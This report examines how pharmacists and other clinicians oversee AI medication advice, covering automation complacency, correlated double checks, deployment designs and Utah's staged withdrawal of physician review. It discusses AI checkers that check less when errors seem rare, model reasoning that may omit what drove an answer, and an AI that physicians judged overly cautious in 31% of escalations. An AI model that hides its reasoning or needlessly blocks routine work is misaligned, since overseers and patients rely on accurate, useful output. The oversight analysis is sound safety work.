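Reviewers may also not realise that they have missed anything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign. They were often highly confident while missing those defects. Some ran generic checks that did not reveal the problem, and others misread evidence of it. In a medication review, a generic check would be to confirm that each interaction on the AI's list is real. A pharmacist could do that perfectly, feel sure of the result and still not notice the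 folic acid.

### Rare errors and reliable systems

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were not reliably worse at telling them from everything else, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one (an effect of 1.8 standard deviations), which could cause more misses. There was no sign that this shift was smaller in professionals such as radiologists than in novices. A pharmacist who rarely sees a wrong recommendation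 might therefore still be able to recognise one, but accept the AI's recommendation when a case is unclear.

Most of these experiments studied a drop from targets in about half of the images to targets in 2% to 5% of them. The drop in flawed outputs would be similar if a much better model cut them from one in two, as in the NHS study, to a few per hundred.

The low-prevalence effect may be smaller in medication review. The experiments involve searching images, whereas a pharmacist reads and reasons. The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and pharmacists seldom get such quick feedback. Caruso and colleagues accept that many laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect for real workplaces. They also accept that the smallest studies reported the largest effects. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead became more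 willing to report a rare category. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect in a search for lesions, possibly because the task was easy.

Rarity is part of the problem, but people also check a machine less when it has worked well. This is automation complacency, where operators monitor a system less often than the task requires and miss failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

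The most direct test of whether better AI makes people check less comes from recruitment. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and told them how good their AI assistant was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, more often accepted its suggestion automatically, and made less accurate decisions than those with the worse AI. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

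Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to explain how a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A person can either make the effort to check a case, which always reveals the right answer, or follow the AI. They check only when they doubt the AI enough to make the effort worthwhile. They are always right with a useless AI, because they check everything, and with a perfect AI, because they can follow it without checking. With an AI between these extremes, they fail to check some cases in which it is wrong. A pharmacist has the same basic choice, although real checking is less reliable than the model assumes, and a pharmacist who fears harming a patient has more reason to check than a recruiter.

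Rewards for accuracy may not solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, considers workers paid only for the accuracy of their final answers. Checking improves those answers only when the AI has made an error. As errors become rarer, each check is less likely to earn the workers anything, and the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit.

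Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one model reviewed another's drafts, 30% of which contained errors, and could look up the facts line by line. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3%, the reviewing model made about seven fewer lookups, on a task where nine covered every line, and the share of cases in which it missed an error rose from zero to 22.5%. It fixed the error whenever it looked up the line that exposed it, so all the misses came from checking less.

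A better model can still reduce harm even if pharmacists check its advice less carefully. Suppose an AI gives harmful advice in 10% of reviews and pharmacists catch 60% of it, so 4% of patients receive harmful advice. A new model gives harmful advice in 2% of reviews, but pharmacists become less careful and catch 30% of it. The share of patients affected falls to 1.4%. In this example, any model with an error rate below 4% would be an improvement even if nobody checked it, provided its errors were no more severe.

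A modest upgrade is riskier. If harmful advice fell only from 10% to 8% of reviews, patients would be worse off if clinicians caught less than half of it. A safety case that applies the old catch rate to the new model will also be wrong. In the first example, the old rate gives an estimate of 0.8% of patients receiving bad advice, when the true figure is 1.4%.

### Less time for each check

A pharmacist with 15 minutes for a patient on 12 medicines has 75 seconds for each, including the conversation. Checking a reference book takes little of that time, but finding a hospital letter can take minutes, and a specialist may not ring back until the next day. A heavy workload should therefore reduce the catch rate more for contextual errors than for factual ones. This is an inference, as no study of medication review has compared the two catch rates under a heavy workload.

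In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, a third had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and most attributed the problems they described to workload that made them rush their checks. People may prefer to blame workload rather than carelessness, but experiments such as *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* offer some support for their explanation.

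The evidence from clinical tasks is weaker. Interruptions made no difference to Lyell and colleagues' students, and a countdown did not lead Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists to make more harmful changes. But neither experiment reproduced a full clinic list, and both gave participants the information they needed on the screen or one click away. Time pressure probably does more damage when clinicians have to look elsewhere for the crucial fact.

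AI could also add to the pressure. If managers expect it to speed up reviews, they may schedule more of them, leaving clinicians no extra time to check its advice.

### Why a second check adds less than expected

A practice worried about missed errors might add a second reviewer, such as a GP who countersigns each change. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrong recommendations, the two together will miss 4% only if their misses are unrelated.

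Suppose a reviewer could identify 80 of 100 wrong recommendations from the coded record alone, while the other 20 look correct unless someone finds a hospital letter. Each reviewer misses 5% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| | Record is enough | Letter needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| One reviewer misses | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Two reviewers both miss | 0.2 | 12.8 | 13 |

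The second reviewer reduces the misses from 20 to 13, well above the 4 predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. Both reviewers found the same cases hard, although they never spoke or influenced each other. A third reviewer of the same kind would still leave about 10 misses. One reviewer who always reads the letters would be more effective. If she missed 5% of the errors in both groups, only five would get through.

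The same reasoning applies to the AI and its first reviewer. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled how a person and a computer tool fail when looking for cancer on X-ray films, focusing on how much their failures overlap. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the dermatology physicians' failures overlapped with those of the AI they consulted.

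Reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors when one influences another. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Westbrook and colleagues observed that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A hazard log that recorded only whether the second check took place would have made double-checking look highly effective.

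In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, nurses cut the second check short because they lacked staff and time, and because repeating it seemed pointless. One said of a familiar dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The rarity of errors can also affect both checkers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who get used to the same low rate of targets tend to err in the same direction, so combining their answers cancels less of the error. Wolfe and colleagues paired searchers to counter the low-prevalence effect, but the pairs did not find more of the rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

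A wrong opinion from an AI may influence a second checker less than one from a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who read mammograms after either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Pairs with an AI first reader were still less accurate overall (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. The radiologists could also see the whole image, so a sceptical reader could find the evidence on screen.

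### Clinicians who know the patient

There is a good argument that human review is well suited to catching this AI's errors. About 86% of its recorded failures were contextual, and clinicians have context that the AI lacks. A GP who had agreed with the 80-year-old woman to stop her heart drugs would not restart them because a computer recommended it. An English pharmacist would be unlikely to accept the ramipril error. On this view, the AI checks interactions and doses without tiring, the clinician knows the patient, and their errors overlap less than those of two similar reviewers.

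The argument is strongest for the 30 failures that involved NHS practice, because any experienced local clinician has the relevant knowledge. For many of the others, it depends on the reviewer knowing the patient. Some of the pharmacists Abuzour and colleagues interviewed carry out reviews across several GP practices, and a pharmacist who does this may never have met the patient. A good review includes a conversation with her, but the pharmacist has to realise that there is something to ask about. The 86% is also a share of failures, not of harm, so it doesn't show that clinicians would catch the most dangerous failures.

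A fairly simple experiment could test the argument. Two practices could each have their clinicians review AI recommendations for their own patients and for the other practice's, with the same full records and appointment times. Researchers would plant errors of all five types, including omissions, and stop any harmful change before it reached a patient. They would count catches by type and record whether the clinician opened a letter or made a call. If knowing the patient matters, clinicians should catch many more contextual errors among their own patients, but about the same number of factual ones. The researchers would need roughly 100 planted errors in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%, and more if individual clinicians differed widely.

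## Deployment designs and what they do to review

A practice can choose software that makes wrong advice harder to accept, which is easier than giving its pharmacists more experience or longer appointments. It can decide whether the pharmacist sees the AI's advice before forming her own view, what happens to the prescription if she does nothing, and how firmly the software words its proposals. Researchers have tested several of these choices with clinicians, mostly to find out whether AI improves their decisions on average. Few studies planted errors in the advice, so the evidence on how often clinicians catch them is largely indirect.

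### Who answers first

In the simplest design, the pharmacist opens the record, sees the AI's proposals, and decides what to do about each. The usual remedy for anchoring is to have her save her own plan before the software shows her the AI's. In both designs, the prescription stays as it is until she changes it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting an AI before answering with consulting it afterward. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group pasted in the case, read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources. They then pasted these answers in, read the AI's analysis and a table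 of agreements and disagreements, and kept or revised their answers.

Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% before they had seen any AI output. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

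This is weak evidence against making clinicians answer first, because the AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group. With advice that good, clinicians score better the more closely they follow it. The AI-first order would therefore look better even if it only made them more deferential. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report separately on cases where the AI was wrong, so their trial can't show which order produces the higher catch rate.

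Having clinicians answer first also leaves a record of what they thought before consulting the AI. In the group that did so, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose after the consultation in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Nobody could have identified those 12 if the AI had gone first. In routine use, a practice could track how often clinicians' plans get worse after they consult the AI.

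Having the physician answer first added a modest amount of time, averaging 57 seconds per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. But both groups had to write out full answers, so the difference would be much bigger for a pharmacist who would otherwise read a list and approve it.

The AI can also anchor on the clinician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The easy fix is to run the AI on the record before the pharmacist answers and hide its answer until she has saved hers.

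Even so, a clinician who already has a plan may not choose well among the AI's suggestions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a plan, read an AI's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then saw the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The AI made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them.

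On the published averages, the health workers declined about 66% of the suggestions that would have moved their plan further from the physician's and 63% of those that would have moved it closer. They would have done nearly as well by choosing at random. They were more selective about prescriptions, where they followed 52% of the helpful suggestions and 35% of the unhelpful ones. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and another AI sorted the suggestions, but it is unlikely that either problem hides a really good ability to tell helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones.

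The health workers reported an AI error in only 0.5% of encounters, perhaps because they had to write an explanation for each report. A practice that relies on a "report a problem" button to count its AI's mistakes will probably find very few of them.

### A checker in the background

The Nairobi clinics that supplied the figures on harmful advice in earlier sections now use a design in which the AI proposes no plan of its own and comments on the clinician's. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool, AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, built it into its record system:

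1. The clinician types notes, tests, a diagnosis or medicines into the record.
2. When the clinician leaves a field, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.
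4. The clinician changes the entry, which triggers a new check, or leaves it alone.

A clinician who only acknowledges the pop-up keeps their own plan, so a mistaken objection causes harm only if the clinician acts on it. If the AI misses a problem, the patient is roughly where they would have been without the AI, unless the green tick has made the clinician less careful.

Penda needed some trial and error to time the check. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In a medication review, the check would need to come before the pharmacist tells the patient about the planned changes.

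Penda gave the tool to half of the clinicians at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, treatment errors were 13% less common among clinicians who had it. The published figures imply errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. The study defined treatment broadly, including patient education and follow-up.

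In the first month, the reduction was 4% and could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached staff, and told clinicians what share of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how they ranked against their peers. That share fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool.

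Copying that ranking would be risky for a practice because it counts every unresolved red alert against the clinician, including any that the clinician was right to overrule. The independent physicians found no treatment error in about 32% of the visits where the treatment alert stayed red. Pharmacists ranked this way would have a reason to follow the AI against their own judgment, which is close to rewarding automation bias. Scoring a sample of their decisions for correctness would be safer.

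The green tick also warrants some caution, because the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the final treatment signal was green. They often disagreed with one another about what counted as an error, so neither percentage is precise.

The 13% in Nairobi could also overstate the improvement in treatment, because the physicians judged it from notes alone. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and better notes can make the same care look better. In Kano, academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients clearly preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have known more about long-term risks, or that the physicians on site knew more about the patients.

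Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice actively caused harm. That conclusion comes from 12 safety reports over ten weeks, and the reports depended on staff noticing problems. In three of the seven reports from clinicians with the tool, the AI had failed to suggest a safer alternative, and one of those three involved a drug contraindicated in early pregnancy. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

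The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button, and two groups of reviewers disagreed about how often its advice was harmful. In an earlier audit, Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 outputs and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. The panel in the study by Agweyu and colleagues found harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations from July to September 2024, when, judging by the dates, the same version was in use. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would find no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 times, so the two groups probably used different standards. Clinicians kept 42% of the harmful recommendations out of their notes, but the dates mean that this figure applies to the button version and not to the background checker.

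The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested the background version from April to July 2025, without extra incentives to use it. Treatment failure did not differ significantly, but reviewers were more likely to rate the treatment plan as appropriate when clinicians had the tool. A panel also examined 1,000 red-alert outputs and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these encounters, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their decision was justified only 28% of the time, so these clinicians did not reliably separate good advice from bad.

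In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, it took 11 minutes either way. Clinicians may have spent less time responding to alerts when nobody was ranking them.

The benefit can still be large for an individual patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would have missed. In medication review, though, this design loses much of AI's appeal because the pharmacist has to complete her own review before the AI can check it, and there are already too few pharmacists.

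### What one click approves

With one-click approval, the AI turns its advice into a finished order. The pharmacist might open a list of five changes, each with the drug, dose and date filled in, and press "approve" or "reject" for each, or "approve all". Alternatively, the software can show the advice as text, and she makes each change herself in the prescribing system.

If unapproved orders wait in a queue, doing nothing leaves the patient's treatment as it was. If they take effect after a deadline unless someone objects, the pharmacist has only a veto, and an order could go through because she was off sick. A buyer should find out which of these a product does, since a vendor could describe either as clinician review. (Utah's staged withdrawal of physician review goes further and removes the check beforehand.)

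Nobody seems to have compared catch rates for one-click and written orders in medication review. It is unclear how well the studies in Nairobi and Kano apply to one-click approval, which makes accepting the AI's advice the easy option. In those studies, following the advice took more work than ignoring it, because a clinician had to go back and rewrite an entry to follow it but could keep the entry with one click or none.

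In Kano, health workers followed an average of about 0.25 helpful prescription suggestions and 0.15 unhelpful ones per patient. If they had approved every prescription suggestion, helpful changes would have roughly doubled and unhelpful ones would have nearly tripled. Pharmacists wouldn't approve everything, but making approval easier would probably let through more of both.

Writing an order can also prompt a check. To stop verapamil, the pharmacist would have to open the prescription, where she might see the dose, the start date and who started it. But she could copy the AI's advice without thinking, and typing orders by hand creates other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong strength.

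As a compromise, the system could fill in everything except the reason the patient takes the drug. The order would stay locked until the pharmacist entered that reason and its source. This would take seconds if the reason was in the record and minutes if it was in a hospital letter. Some pharmacists would guess, but in the verapamil case the empty box would at least have prompted the pharmacist to ask why the patient was taking the drug.

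Software could also offer several options instead of one. Medical Economics (2025) describes a trial in which doctors who saw two to four suitable alternatives were more likely to change a patient's existing plan. The effect was stronger when that plan was to refill an opioid prescription. A list removes the single default, but the number of alternatives still influences the decision. All the options were reasonable, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors would notice a dangerous one.

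### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

Software can also show how far to trust each piece of advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two signals together on 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy score with a coloured traffic light. This score was the average of scores from three AI models of different families.

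Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most direct evidence here that a change in design can protect clinicians from wrong advice. Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the team's 2025 trial, which used a different model. The 7.6-point difference is between average scores, so it doesn't show how many of the planted errors physicians rejected.

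Everyone in the treatment group saw both the reminder and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the combined effect, because physicians could use it to identify which recommendations to doubt, whereas the reminder was the same for every case.

If so, the benefit depends on whether the three models can recognise the error. This may have been easier in the study than it would be in practice, because the researchers had planted the errors. When a model makes a mistake unprompted, other models may well make it too. Three models might have given the verapamil advice a green light, which could be worse than no light. They would all have read the same coded record, which showed heart failure, verapamil and a genuine warning against combining them, and none would have had the hospital letter.

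The consistency of the model's answers is a signal that is easier to obtain. Software could run the same record through the model several times overnight and show the pharmacist where the answers differed. That would expose unstable advice, but not a mistake the model makes every time. With a model as inconsistent as the one in the NHS study, it would also mark the advice for most patients as uncertain.

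### When explanations help

Many AI reviewers print a reason under each proposal, in the hope that a bad reason will alert the pharmacist to bad advice. She reads both and decides whether to accept the proposal. If she does nothing, the prescription stays the same.

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2023 with discouraging results. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. *AI Consilium* also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer, so a pharmacist who checks that reasoning carefully may be checking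 something that had little to do with the recommendation.

Explanations may still help with some errors. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study mostly kept a correct answer when nothing seemed to support the AI's wrong one, so explanations should help pharmacists catch plain factual errors, such as the claim that Monomil XL is an opioid. But explanations could make the verapamil error harder to catch, because the reason given for it was true.

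A more useful explanation would list what the AI looked for and did not find. For example, "Reason for verapamil: not in the record" is shorter than a paragraph about heart failure and identifies the missing information. Length matters because eight of the 18 health workers in Kano who answered the question said the AI's advice was too wordy.

### A second AI as checker

A practice can have a second AI check the first AI's recommendations before the pharmacist sees them. The second AI reads the patient's record and the draft recommendations, then either corrects the draft or attaches its objections. The prescription still doesn't change unless the pharmacist acts.

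Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on the NOHARM cases: a model that reviewed its own answer, a chain in which one model revised another's answer, and a group in which a final model combined the others' separate answers. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed themselves. But teams did not always beat the best single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, presumably because a weak one can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

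Wu and colleagues think mixed teams do better because their models make partly different errors. In medication review, models that read the same coded record would still lack the same information, so giving the second AI different sources, such as hospital letters, free-text notes and a drug reference, might help more.

A second AI is also one of the few designs that could catch omissions such as the missing folic acid, if it makes its own list before reading the first AI's. Everett and colleagues found that the AI echoed clinicians' diagnoses, which suggests that a second AI could echo the first. Letting models debate until they agree may not help. Bokov and colleagues cite work in which pressure for consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

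Cost and delay are minor obstacles to using teams of models. Bokov and colleagues cite a benchmark in which teams were only moderately more accurate than single models, processed over ten times as much text, and took more than twice as long. But the single model in the Nairobi trial cost about four US cents per patient, so ten times that would be about 40 cents, and the delay hardly matters if the software runs overnight.

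The NOHARM results for teams of AI models measure the AI's answers, not a clinician's decisions. If the second AI corrects the draft silently, the pharmacist will see fewer errors and may check less carefully. If it instead shows her where the two models disagreed, she knows where to look, which probably raises the share of errors she catches. But a second AI that flags too many disagreements would add false alarms.

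### "Stop diltiazem" or "Review cardiac medications"

The wording of the advice affects how easily someone can carry it out without reading it. Normand and colleagues demand firm proposals, which makes sense for an evaluation because a grader can decide whether stopping diltiazem is right, while hardly anyone could object to advice to review it.

In a working practice, a firm recommendation can be followed without checking the patient's other medicines. A clinician has to look at those medicines to carry out "Review cardiac medications", whereas anyone with access to the prescribing system can carry out "Stop diltiazem" after reading only those two words. If the system has one-click approval, a single click turns the advice into an order. Developers who tune a system to give clear, gradable answers may therefore also make its mistakes easier to act on.

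Vague advice isn't much better. It leaves all the work to a pharmacist who has 15 minutes, and after a few dozen instructions to review something, she would probably stop reading them.

Conditional advice avoids both problems by stating what to find out and what to do in each case. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested a system that gives this kind of advice. In one case, a 68-year-old patient depended on oxygen and had lung cancer that seemed to have returned. The system ranked gentle radiotherapy first but listed what doctors needed to establish beforehand, including whether the cancer was back and whether the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment. It then stated when to proceed and when to give palliative care instead.

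In an offline test, 250 physicians wrote 2,250 treatment strategies. Strategies written with the system averaged 66 on a 100-point scale of how fully they met experts' requirements for the case, compared with 61 for those written with a reference search that used the same knowledge base and 53 for those written unaided. The biggest gains were in stating alternative treatments and the conditions for each. Since the system prints such conditions, some physicians may have copied them. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether physicians caught more of the system's errors.

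For the woman on verapamil, conditional advice might read: "Verapamil may be worsening her heart failure. The record does not show why she takes it. If it controls her heart rate, agree a replacement with the heart failure team before stopping." This takes longer to read than "Stop verapamil immediately", but a pharmacist who follows it without thinking further will still ask whether the drug controls the patient's heart rate.

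When the AI attaches a condition to a treatment, the clinician has to follow the condition too. In Kano, the AI told one health worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, but the same mistake could have led to needless treatment. For high-risk drugs, software should therefore enforce the condition as well as display it, for example by locking the order until someone records the test result or the reason for the prescription.

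### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | If the clinician does nothing | Errors it may help to catch | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | Treatment stays the same | The clinician's oversights, but few of the AI's errors | About 10.5 minutes per written case | One randomised trial of 70 physicians, no planted errors |
| Own judgement first | Treatment stays the same | AI omissions, and advice that conflicts with the clinician's plan | 1 to 1.5 minutes more per case | The same trial, plus 660 patients in Kano who showed weak filtering |
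| Background safety net | The clinician's own plan goes ahead | The clinician's errors | 3.4 minutes more per visit in one study, none in the next | Two large studies in live care, too small for rare harms |
| One-click approval | Orders wait, or take effect at a deadline | Typing mistakes | Probably the quickest | No direct comparison |
| Orders the clinician writes | Treatment stays the same | Advice that conflicts with details of the prescription | Seconds to minutes per change | No direct comparison |
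| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Depends on the ordering system | Errors that other models recognise | Probably a glance | One randomised trial of 72 physicians, with planted errors |
| Explanations | Depends on the ordering system | Plain factual errors; plausible errors may get harder to catch | Reading time | A few experiments, mostly discouraging |
| Second AI | Depends on the ordering system | Omissions, and errors the models don't share | None if it runs beforehand, apart from reading objections | Benchmark only, no clinicians |
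| Conditional advice | The change waits, if the software enforces the condition | Advice that ignores a missing fact | More reading | One offline study that did not count errors caught |

A practice can combine most of these designs, and it needn't use the strongest protection for every medicine. Having pharmacists record their own plan before seeing the AI's advice for every patient would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. A practice could require this only where a wrong change could do serious harm, such as with anti-clotting drugs and drugs that control heart rate, and for a small random sample of other reviews. The sample would show how often pharmacists' plans get worse after they see the AI's advice, including for medicines nobody had considered risky.

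Some designs would undermine each other if combined. If the same three models correct the draft and then set the traffic light, the light will nearly always be green, because the models have already removed every error they could recognise. Pharmacists would learn to trust a green light that could no longer alert them to the remaining errors.

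## Utah's staged withdrawal of physician review

In nearly all the designs researchers have tested, a clinician decides before a prescription changes. Utah has agreed to let Doctronic, an American telehealth company, remove that step in stages for an AI that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. Physicians at first approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, later check renewals after they have gone, and eventually check only a sample. The pilot went live in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), and still seemed to be at the first stage in autumn 2026. It has therefore produced figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, but none on what happens to patients when no physician checks first.

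### How renewal differs from medication review

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the medicine's label. The software compares the photograph with data from Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. The AI then asks about the drug's purpose, whether it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

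The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only about 190 listed medicines. It could not have told the woman on verapamil to stop. Its typical dangerous mistake would be to renew a drug that someone should have stopped or adjusted. Diltiazem, for example, is on the list as a treatment for high blood pressure, and a patient could have developed heart failure since a doctor first prescribed it. The AI asks about new illnesses, but it relies heavily on the patient's answers.

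Patients asking for a renewal have usually taken the drug for some time without serious harm, so a wrong renewal is probably less dangerous on average than a wrong new prescription. The AI can also make far fewer kinds of error than one that reviews a whole list of medicines and proposes changes. Good results in Utah would therefore be weak evidence that a pharmacist could safely stop checking medication reviews.

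### Three phases without pass marks

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
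| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement names these measures but doesn't set a score Doctronic must reach on any of them. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), an April letter to the state's medical board, the state promises that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before physicians stop approving renewals in advance, but it doesn't define that phrase. Officials may have a number in mind, but outsiders can't check whether the company has met it.

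Under the agreement, physicians check the first 250 patients in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which draws on reporting by Politico, instead says physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

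The list sorts its medicines into nine classes, so checking 250 prescriptions per class would mean up to 2,250 in all. A total of 250 patients would average little more than one for each of the roughly 190 drugs, and common medicines will take up most of the places. Physicians could finish phase one without seeing a single renewal of some of the rarer drugs. They could also see no serious errors even if the system makes them. If one renewal in 200 were seriously dangerous, 250 renewals would include none about 29% of the time.

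### Checking after the prescription has gone out

In phase two, physicians review as many decisions as before, but only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, when the patient may already have the tablets. Their catch rate therefore falls to zero however careful they are, because it counts only errors stopped before the prescription is sent.

Retrospective review can still reduce harm by shortening the time a patient spends on the wrong treatment. If a physician spots a mistaken 90-day renewal after a week and reaches the patient the next day, the patient has taken the drug for eight days instead of 90. This protects well against harm that builds up slowly, such as a diuretic (a drug that increases urination) disturbing blood salt levels. It does much less for a patient on an anti-clotting drug who bleeds on the third day.

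The delay before review therefore matters a great deal, but the agreement sets no deadline. The state's April letter requires review "soon after" the prescription is issued. Reversing a renewal also takes more work than refusing one, because somebody has to contact the pharmacy and the patient. Physicians may therefore let doubtful cases stand, though nobody has yet measured whether they do.

In phase three, review is mainly a way to measure errors. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 20 were wrong, a sample of 5% to 10% would be expected to include one or two of the 20 and would not help the other patients. A pharmacist still sees every prescription, labeled as AI-issued, before dispensing it and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist can therefore catch errors before the patient receives the drug, but may know little about the patient beyond their other prescriptions.

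### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

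| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| AI escalated (280) | 193 | 87 (thought it overly cautious) |

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number of requests, though the Fierce Healthcare article says the sample was small. If there were 250 requests, for example, the 9% would represent about 16 renewals, and the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 14%.

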